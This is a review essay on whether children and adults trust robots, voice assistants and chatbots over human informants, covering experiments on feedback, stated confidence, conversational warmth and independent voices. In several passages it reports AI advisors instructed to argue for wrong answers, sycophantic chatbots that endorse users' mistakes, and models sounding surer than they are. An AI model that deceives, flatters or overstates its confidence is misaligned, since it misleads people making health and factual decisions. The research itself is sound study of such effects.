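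Three-year-olds have more difficulty relying on a robot's record of accuracy. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy inside a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, 3-year-olds asked the robot for help more often than the human, so they had noticed which one pointed more accurately. But Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, report that 3-year-olds hesitated to accept a competent robot's answer over an incompetent human's, while 5-year-olds chose the accurate robot's answer even though the robot showed very little agency.

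An earlier study from Concordia University had a similar result with a Nao robot and a young woman on video. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* reports that 3-year-olds had no preference and 5-year-olds much preferred the competent robot. A child who went only by competence would have chosen the robot, so the 3-year-olds' lack of preference suggests that they gave some weight to the woman being human. But even between two women, the 3-year-olds tested by Pasquini and colleagues favoured the one with a perfect record only 67% of the time, so a fairly small preference for humans could have cancelled out the robot's better record.

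Robots can influence older children even about things the children can see for themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* describes a 2018 experiment in which children said which two of four lines were the same length. They were right 87% of the time on their own and 75% when several robots gave wrong answers. Children may think a robot lacks something a person has, but they sometimes defer to it anyway.

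### Alexa or the teacher

In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared voice assistants with people in two experiments with American children aged 4 to 6. Each child saw pictures of the assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home) and either "a child like you" or a teacher from their school. For five questions, such as how fish breathe underwater, children first chose whom to ask. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each source and asked which one the child liked.

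One explanation was informative, saying for example that fish take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it. The other was circular, adding only that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. For half the children, the assistant always gave the informative explanations, and for the other half, the person did.

Significantly more children favoured the assistant than the other child (among 143 participants) or the teacher (among 167), both when choosing whom to ask and after hearing the explanations. The quality of the explanations mattered more when the person was a teacher. More children favoured the teacher when the teacher gave the informative explanations, but still no more than favoured the assistant. At the end, the children were asked who was better at answering science questions. Those who had heard the better explanations from the teacher were evenly split, while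 those who had heard them from the assistant chose the assistant.

Haber and colleagues suggest that children judge people by the quality of their explanations but may not apply the same test to machines. Their method cannot really show that children hold the two to different standards, because each child had to pick either the teacher or the assistant. A good explanation that drew a child to the teacher therefore also drew that child away from the assistant.

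The comparison also favoured the assistant in other ways. Children knew the device from their own lives, whereas the teacher was a stranger shown in a picture. The two explanations did not contradict each other, so a child could like the assistant's explanation without disbelieving the teacher. The 6-year-olds leaned more toward the teacher than the 4-year-olds did, perhaps because more of them had been taught by one.

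Haber and colleagues describe an earlier, much smaller study in which about 30 children aged 5 and 6 preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals, but were no more likely to accept its answers than a person's. The same gap between asking and believing appeared in Mao's thesis.

### ChatGPT or a parent

Researchers can now test a stronger machine, conversational AI, and some have also used human informants the child knows. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes a study by Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University, with 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a parent on the phone in a nearby room and ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet. For each of 21 questions, the child picked one of the two, and only that one answered.

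Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the Moon. Seven were about the child's own life, and seven were about other people's behaviour, such as what it means if somebody looks at you a lot but says nothing. The results below give the average scores as shares of questions.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds who asked ChatGPT | Eight-year-olds who asked ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 66% | 65% |
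| Other people's behaviour | 70% | 70% |
| The child's own life | 31% | 20% |

Surprisingly, children treated the questions in the middle row much like questions about the Moon, though they should have saved them for their parents if they thought that understanding people takes a person. Most children (82%), including 94% of the eight-year-olds, said the AI could make mistakes, but only one eight-year-old in 35 thought that their parent knew more. One child said that the AI "knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me". For a child who reasons this way, being human matters only when it makes someone more likely to know the answer.

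Astor and colleagues did not ask the children why they chose as they did. The children had chatted with the AI for about five minutes beforehand, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. They only chose whether to ask their parent or ChatGPT and never heard the two disagree, so the study does not show that they would believe a chatbot over a parent.

Health questions reverse the preference. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a grown-up over a chatbot 60% of the time, a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, and a doctor over a grown-up 96% of the time. Since the doctor and the grown-up are both human, the last preference must come from expertise, and it is far stronger than the preference for a grown-up over a chatbot. Some children explained their choices by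 saying that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but cannot experience anything or empathise.

For general information, the pattern is closer to the Swedish one. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman write that by age 7 children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults and friends as a source of science facts, news and predictions. The preference for predictions is odd because a device cannot look up future events. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 to compare Google with a person on past, present and future events. Children who think Google knows the future have probably overextended a correct belief that it can find things out.

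Older children seem to judge chatbots more carefully than younger ones do. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle school students trusted the chatbots they had built more than the design quality justified, while high school students' trust was more conditional and matched the quality better. Some children judged a chatbot by whether it served its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct. The two age groups had different lessons and schedules, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

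### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they used different human informants. The human was a stranger on video in most of the robot experiments, an unnamed teacher or child in the study of voice assistants, the child's own parent in the Swedish study, and a doctor in the questions about health. Children treated the doctor and the unnamed grown-up so differently that an average preference for "humans" would mean little.

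The subject of the question matters for a similar reason. A parent remembers a child's first word, and ChatGPT has no access to it. But a parent may not know the distance to the Moon, which ChatGPT can probably give. The machines also differ. Nao can walk and wave, but nothing about it shows a 3-year-old that it has access to information, whereas a child who uses Alexa at home has watched it answer questions for years.

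The effect of age is harder to interpret because it runs in more than one direction. Between about 3 and 5, children get better at following an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. Among 4- to 6-year-olds, the older children favored the teacher more than the younger ones did. By 7, many children prefer technology for facts. These changes are compatible if children are learning what each source is good for: first that a machine can be right, then that teachers know about science, and later that a search engine covers more topics than either. But no single study has followed children through all these ages with the same machine and the same person, so this remains a guess. Di Dio and colleagues found roughly equal trust in a human and a robot, but that result is an average over ages 3 to 9 and could easily hide shifts in both directions.

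Children tend to favor a machine more when choosing whom to ask than when choosing whom to believe, because asking a robot is fun and has no downside. Studies that measure only whom children ask will therefore overestimate how often they would side with a machine in a real disagreement.

### Thinking and feeling

If being human does count, it may be because people have minds. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested which parts of a mind affect trust. They showed 287 American children aged 6 to 9 pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one could understand, remember and choose, another could feel happy, sad or loving, and a third could feel hunger and pain. The first two of their three studies also included a fourth robot that could do none of these things.

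Each of these capacities made children more eager to learn from the robot. On a scale from 0 to 3, children in the second study rated how much they wanted to learn from it at 2.02 for the thinking robot, 1.62 for the feeling one, 1.51 for the one with bodily sensations and 0.99 for the one with none of these capacities. They thought the feeling robot was the nicest.

In the final study, 96 children chose between a thinking robot and a feeling robot. Half of them heard the robots give different names for an unfamiliar object, and from about age seven and a half, these children sided with the thinking robot more often than chance. The other half decided which robot's example to follow in giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and they showed no preference at any age. They heard only that the robots had given different amounts, which left them little to judge by, even though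 the feeling robot had been described as knowing right from wrong.

For facts, children valued the human quality that makes an informant competent, and warmth did not make up for its absence. The experiment did not include a person for comparison, so it cannot show whether a thinking robot would have matched a human. Describing a robot in human terms may not remove every difference between it and a person. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, found that preschoolers took a person's gaze as a sign of what the person liked but did not interpret a robot's gaze this way. If children don't interpret an informant's gaze, it has fewer ways to show them what it knows or intends, and a chatbot, which has no gaze, can do so only through words.

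### The same advice under different labels

With adults, researchers usually study this question by giving people identical advice and labeling it as coming from either a human or an AI. The label can matter because people expect one source to be more accurate at the task, or because they care who is speaking even if they expect both to be equally accurate. Only the second reason would mean that being human counts in itself.

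The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues partly separated these reasons, because the label had an effect even though the stated accuracy was the same for both sources. Participants may have preferred one kind of source, but they may also have doubted the stated accuracy. Someone who thinks computers are bad at guessing a stranger's income may not believe that one is right four times out of five.

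In medical comparisons by Longoni and colleagues, a better record helped an AI less than it helped a person. This is perhaps the clearest sign that adults prefer humans for reasons other than accuracy. The preference was small, since participants still chose the AI when it had the better record.

People who don't know whether advice came from an AI or a human have to judge it on its content. In a blind comparison of an AI's advice with that of the ethics columnist of The New York Times, 59.6% of people preferred the AI's. The columnist might have won under his own name, but it would be hard to attribute that to his being human, because he also has a reputation as an expert. And people don't always prefer the human when the sources are labeled, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues found with compassionate replies.

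Labeling a source as human or AI seems to affect how much people trust it more than whether they accept what it says. Aydin and Malle describe how people can find an AI persuasive without trusting it. Similarly, in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, labeling a reply as human raised trust in it without making it more persuasive.

Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports on a study in which 1,502 adults considered health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice fitted their intuitions often mattered more, and this was true for both human and AI sources.

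This result supports the view that people apply the same checks to both kinds of informant, with a modest bonus for the human. It also partly fits the view that people side with whoever agrees with them, because intuitive advice matches what they expect, though not necessarily what they want. This is a problem because true medical advice can be surprising. Many people assume that anything sold without a prescription is harmless, so the chatbot's answer about the cold remedy may sound more natural to the woman than the pharmacist's warning. Being human would help the pharmacist persuade her, but saying something unexpected would make it harder, and in this study unexpectedness often had the stronger effect.

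## Whether a record of right and wrong answers changes the choice

Someone who uses a chatbot every day has some experience of how often it is right. If people judge an AI as they judge each other, that experience should affect whom they believe when a person contradicts it. The preschoolers in the naming experiments could recognise an informant's mistakes at once. But adults mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may read many wrong answers without noticing.

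*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether adults learn from an AI's errors. Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates forward, and said how sure they were. The questions were tricky, and people got only about half of them right.

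Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for and authorised the AI to lie. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer.

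| Experiment | Advisor | Correct answers shown after each conversation | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Figures from different experiments are not directly comparable, because participants were almost guessing on the last question in some experiments and felt nearly certain of the answer in others.

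### When people learn who was right

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each conversation. An AI with a perfect record persuaded far more of them than one that had been wrong all four times, so they did learn from the feedback. But 61% still followed the AI that had always been wrong, even though students with this AI rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they had been so unsure on these questions.

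Whether 61% is unreasonably high depends on what the students expected beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how a record should change expectations:

expected accuracy = (S × prior expectation + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. After four errors, they should expect it to be right 57% of the time (8/14). If they held the opinion only as firmly as if they had seen two answers, they should expect 27%. A student with years of good experience of chatbots could therefore excuse four errors more easily than a newcomer. However, the researchers had not said that this advisor was a chatbot, and four errors in a row might suggest that something was wrong with this particular advisor.

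A good record can also mislead people. When the AI that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, it persuaded 96% of the students. Across all three groups, students were right on the last question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. They had learned how accurate the AI had been, but this didn't help them notice when its accuracy changed.

Students also could not tell why the AI had been wrong. Those who had talked to the always-wrong AI rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. The second explanation was correct. A record of errors doesn't show whether an informant lacks competence or goodwill, and the difference affects how far a user should trust it on other subjects. An AI that lacks competence in physics may still give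 good advice about recipes, while one used to sell a product may be accurate on every subject except that product.

### When nobody tells them

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but never showed them the correct answers. This time, the AI's record made no difference. The AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of students, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

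These two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore decided at random which of 420 students would see the correct answers. They also made the AI's task harder. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

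When students received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer after an AI with a perfect record contradicted it, compared with 21% when the AI had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the always-right AI and 48% for the always-wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. The hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a source of hints that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People therefore don't need a relationship with an AI to take its record into account.

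In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded 81% of them if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% if it was arguing for the wrong one. Students often resisted its false claims but, worryingly, were no less likely to believe it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

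### Trust that starts high

The AI was persuasive from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it gave right answers. In the fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. After a mix of right and wrong answers it was 55%.

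A good record may still increase the AI's success. The AI argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last one, which inflated the starting figure. When the researchers compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be assigned a true or a false answer, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and another version of it gave a less certain result.

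*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that human advisors gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they earn it. The greater weight people give to errors is therefore not simply the intolerance of machines' errors that Dietvorst and colleagues described.

One explanation is that people learn more from answers that surprise them. In a common model of learning, trust changes after each answer in proportion to the gap between what a person expected and what happened. Someone who thinks an AI has a 65% chance of being right has a gap of 0.35 if it is right and 0.65 if it is wrong. If they learn equally readily from both, a wrong answer lowers their trust almost twice as much as a right answer raises it. This ratio grows with their initial trust.

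Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 200 adults who judged 50 times whether an AI was right, and found out after each judgement whether they were correct. The AI said which colour of moving dots was more common and how confident it was. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. But when high confidence was a sign that the AI was wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use it. Immediate feedback can therefore teach people to correct for an AI's overconfidence, though many struggle when they must reverse their usual assumptions.

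People don't always change their estimate of an AI's accuracy after learning whether it was right. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 rounds in which 240 people saw an AI's answer on grammar, travel or a picture, learned whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, participants gave exactly the same estimate as before. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected, and their changes were on average close to what the formula above gives. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because they may have rounded their answer or thought a small change was not worth reporting.

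### Human advisors with the same record

The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them act as advisors, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers after each conversation.

Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was an AI and 65% when it was a human. The AI already had a large lead in the first conversation, where it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it and the human advisors persuaded 50%. Compared with a mixed record, a perfect one helped the AI a great deal but made no significant difference for the humans. In the final conversation, an AI that had been wrong half the time was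 about as persuasive as a person who had always been right (55% and 51%).

A good record didn't help the human advisors, which is strange because people usually rely more on someone who has been right. The most likely reason is that the humans were often right but couldn't say why. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for the AI. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5%. One human advisor claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Someone who hears this and then learns that the advisor's answer was correct might well think the advisor was lucky.

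Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They thought the always-right humans and the always-right AI had said incorrect things at about the same rate, but rated the AI 5.4 out of 7 for reliability and the humans 4.3. Alternatively, people may expect machines to be more consistent than humans, and so treat a machine's past answers as a better guide to its next one. If poor explanations were the problem, a pharmacist who can explain her warnings should benefit more from a good record than these advisors did.

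Arguing for the right answer seemed to matter more to the humans' success than to the AI's. In the last conversation, the humans persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that people detect a human's false claims more easily than an AI's.

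Much of the humans' gap also came from people arguing against their own beliefs. The researchers assigned positions at random, so advisors argued against their original answer in 48% of conversations. In the last conversation, advisors who did this persuaded 74% of participants when their assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Among advisors who argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may be bad at arguing for something they believe is false. A sister who sincerely gives wrong advice would not have that difficulty, so her listener would be less likely to notice the error.

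Being assigned a position probably doesn't explain why humans were less persuasive overall, because advisors did about equally well whether or not they were defending their own answer. But the advisors were strangers with no special knowledge, and the result could be quite different with a doctor or a friend.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to the words "AI" and "human", because it called both "an advisor". It mainly compared what the two kinds of advisor wrote. Of the people with an AI advisor, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. Those with a human advisor did no better than chance, and slightly more than half of them thought they had been talking to an AI.

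More importantly, no participant had to choose between an AI and another person who disagreed. The AI contradicted the participant's own answer, and people may abandon their own guess about helium balloons more readily than they would dismiss a pharmacist. The participants also had no money at stake, so they had little reason to stick to their answers.

### How people judge an advisor without feedback

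Older experiments suggest that people can learn who is reliable without being told the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisors, each with a photograph and a voice, gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even among participants who received no feedback on individual answers.

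Participants could do this by noticing how often each advisor agreed with them. If a is the participant's accuracy, b is the advisor's, and the two make their errors independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisors on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. This difference is a weak clue to which advisor is better, because even after 100 questions with each, there is about a one in seven chance that the worse advisor will have agreed at least as often. People can judge advisors more accurately by paying most attention to the questions they feel sure about, because an advisor who contradicts them there is more likely to be wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy "agreement-in-confidence".

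The experiments by Jones and colleagues removed this clue. In the first four conversations, every AI agreed with the participant exactly twice, whatever its record. Participants had been highly confident in all four of their original answers, but two were wrong, so an AI that was always right contradicted them as often as one that was always wrong. Participants also had only four conversations to learn from, compared with 100 encounters with each advisor in the dot experiment.

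The experiments by Jones and colleagues were an unusually hard test because people's firm beliefs about trick questions are presumably right less often than their firm beliefs about their own jobs or home towns. A plumber who asks a chatbot about pipes would probably discover its limits without help, so the results apply better to a plumber who asks about medicines.

The form of the answers also affects how easily people can spot a poor advisor. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people for the years of historical events, and the advisors gave a year and a range around it. An advisor who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, and one who gives a range of several centuries is admitting doubt. When there are only two options, a wrong answer rarely looks so absurd, and a fluent AI can make it sound sensible.

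Other experiments also show that people often fail to learn about advisors without feedback, so the problem is not limited to conversations with AI. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 377 people estimate how heavy strangers were from photographs, with the help of a fictional advisor. With free feedback, participants gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without it, the weights were 0.77 and 0.79.

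More practice seems to help people choose the more accurate advisor when they get no feedback. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two virtual advisors after trying both. After 60 rounds with each advisor on the dot task, people without feedback chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. After only 15 historical-date questions with each advisor, people without feedback chose the more accurate one 45% of the time, no better than chance, while a separate group who had received feedback did so 67% of the time.

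Without feedback, people may also come to trust whoever agrees with them. Jaquiery and Yeung found that people answering questions about dates without feedback chose the more agreeable of two advisors 63% of the time. With feedback, they had no clear preference. In a second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, participants without feedback rated agreeable advisors as more competent, but their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Agreement is a sensible clue to accuracy if an advisor forms its opinions independently, but a poor one if it adapts them to the user, as sycophantic chatbots do. Users will therefore overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot that endorses their mistakes and underestimate that of a friend who corrects them.

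### When the answer comes late or never

Whether people learn from a chatbot's errors in daily life will therefore depend a good deal on the subject. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula or gives directions to a station, the user soon finds out whether it was right. With advice about diet, investments or careers, the user may not find out for years, and by then may have forgotten who gave it.

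Some results come quickly but are hard to interpret. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is rejected can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Jones and colleagues also note that some historical, political and personal questions never get a decisive answer.

The woman with the prescription has a similar problem. Suppose taking the two medicines together would harm one person in 50. If she believes the chatbot and takes both, she will most likely feel fine, even though the pharmacist was right to warn her. If she believes the pharmacist and doesn't combine them, she will never find out whether they would have harmed her. Either way, she doesn't get the clear correction that made people in the experiments more cautious.

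She could check the leaflet or ask another pharmacist, but people don't always check. When Sah and colleagues charged a small price for feedback, only 44% of participants ever bought it. The share was 35% when the advisor sounded confident and 53% when the advisor didn't, although confident advisors were wrong just as often.

The pharmacist's objection could serve as feedback on the chatbot. But in these experiments the researchers showed the correct answers on screen, and participants had little reason to doubt them. The woman has to decide whether the pharmacist is right before she can count the disagreement as an error by the chatbot. If she sides with the chatbot, she may count it as an error by the pharmacist and trust the pharmacist less next time. Jones and colleagues leave open whether people can learn how far to trust an AI from corrections by sources that can also be wrong.

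## How confidence and the number of voices change the choice

If the woman with the prescription can't tell whether the chatbot or the pharmacist has been right more often, she can still notice how sure each sounds and how many others agree with each. These cues may be less useful with an AI than with people, because an AI can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and if she asks two more chatbots, they may have learned from much the same data as the first.

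### What models know and what users think they know

When a language model answers a question, it gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's impressions of whether the model was right. In the first experiment, 122 American adults each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some read answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to exam questions, and others read answers from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions.

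For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models had given the right one a higher probability about 75% of the time on exam questions and 78% on trivia. Participants rated the right one higher only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the people reading the models' explanations.

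Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This is less surprising, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. These are old models, and newer models' answers may indicate uncertainty more clearly.

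In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Participants gave lower ratings when the wording expressed more doubt. They also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

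Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model may sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also commit to an answer first and then produce the text that best fits it, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have already made was right.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" for a low probability and "sure" for a high one. In these cases, participants were better at judging the model's accuracy, but they did not answer the exam questions any more accurately themselves. They knew too little to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

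Unlike these participants, the woman can turn to the pharmacist when the chatbot is unsure, so an honest expression of doubt should be more useful to her than it was to them.

### Friendly answers and false claims

A conversational manner can also make false information more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people use a health assistant that gave misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational assistant more.

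The conversational style seems to have worked by weakening people's assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. A newspaper account, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), adds that the conversational version greeted people, made small talk and remembered details from earlier in the chat. According to this account, participants found it less robotic but no more accurate or objective, which suggests that they trusted it more without thinking it knew more.

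Some participants could check the information by clicking a button, and trust fell only among those who did. Seeing a warning icon alone made no difference. Since the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The style may simply raise belief in both, which would help users whenever the assistant was right.

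Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a friendly chatbot style with both right and wrong answers. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For some participants, it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI before choosing one of four answers.

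The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on chatbots too much. But the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may have made people more likely to agree with either kind of answer. People who saw a wrong answer from the friendly chatbot were not significantly less accurate, which is possible because someone who rejects one wrong answer can still pick another.

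Participants disagreed with the chatbot far more often when they thought a question was too hard for it. This led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

### When an AI admits doubt

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time. It marks three-quarters of its answers as sure, and 95% of those are right. It marks the rest as unsure, and 55% of those are right. A friend who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question disagrees with it. By the odds formula for two independent sources, the AI has an 89% chance of being right if it marked its answer as sure and a 34% chance if it marked it as unsure. The user would therefore do better to believe the AI in the first case and the friend in the second.

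If the AI instead hedged every answer, the hedging would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right would be 71% in every disagreement. A user who trusted it less because of the hedging would reject some good advice along with the bad. Stated uncertainty is therefore useful if it leads people to rely on an AI less when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

Telling people how confident an AI is has mostly failed to improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Numerical confidence scores made people more selective in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the paper also describes. People accepted advice with a high score more often than advice with a low score, but their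 decisions did not improve because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem with the exam questions.

General warnings seem to have similar limits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the model's low-confidence words highlighted, and others got advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But the methods generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and some participants became more confident after making a poor choice.

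Highlighting can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. Perhaps marking a few words made the rest look safe. People became less confident in their own final answers when they saw either a single statement of uncertainty about the AI's whole answer or marks on uncertain relations within it. Those who saw the marks on relations also clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They reported relying more on the AI, including on its expressions of uncertainty, so they may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

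An AI's past accuracy is a better cue than its stated confidence, when people can observe it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* also cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people thought its answers were correct, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. Someone who has seen an AI make mistakes therefore depends less on how sure it sounds.

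None of these experiments gave participants a human informant who disagreed with the AI. A chatbot that says it isn't certain about a drug interaction may well persuade the woman to follow her pharmacist, even though similar hedging had little effect on people who had nobody else to ask.

### One AI against several people

The number of people who disagree with an AI can matter as much as how accurate each of them is. If each person is right with the same probability h and they all judge independently, the formula for one person extends to any number, n:

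odds for the AI = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]ⁿ

Each further objection divides the odds again. The table applies this to an AI that is right 85% of the time and people who are each right 70% of the time.

| People who disagree with the AI | AI's chance of being right if they judge independently | AI's chance of being right if they all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 51% | 71% |
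| 3 | 31% | 71% |

If two people independently disagree with the AI, the two sides are almost equally likely to be right. If three do, the user should side with them, even though each is less accurate than the AI. But if all three are repeating the same article or acquaintance, they count as one informant, and the AI's chance of being right returns to 71%.

Often the user doesn't know whether the people relied on one source or reached their answers independently. Suppose the two are equally likely before anyone speaks. If three people then all contradict the AI, the AI has a 64% chance of being right, much closer to the 71% for a shared source than to the 31% for independent people. People who share a source always agree with each other, whereas three independent people often don't, so agreement among the three makes a shared source more likely.

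For example, the woman's sister, neighbour and colleague might all say that she shouldn't mix the two medicines. She should take their agreement very seriously if they learned this from three different doctors, but if they all saw the same post online, she has heard only one opinion. Asking them how they know would help her more than asking a fourth person.

In their crowd-counting experiments, Bogert and colleagues told participants that advice came from either 5,000 other people or an algorithm trained on 5,000 images. In the first of three experiments, each participant saw only one of these labels, and the advice was always correct. Participants gave the advice about 0.11 more weight when they thought it came from the algorithm.

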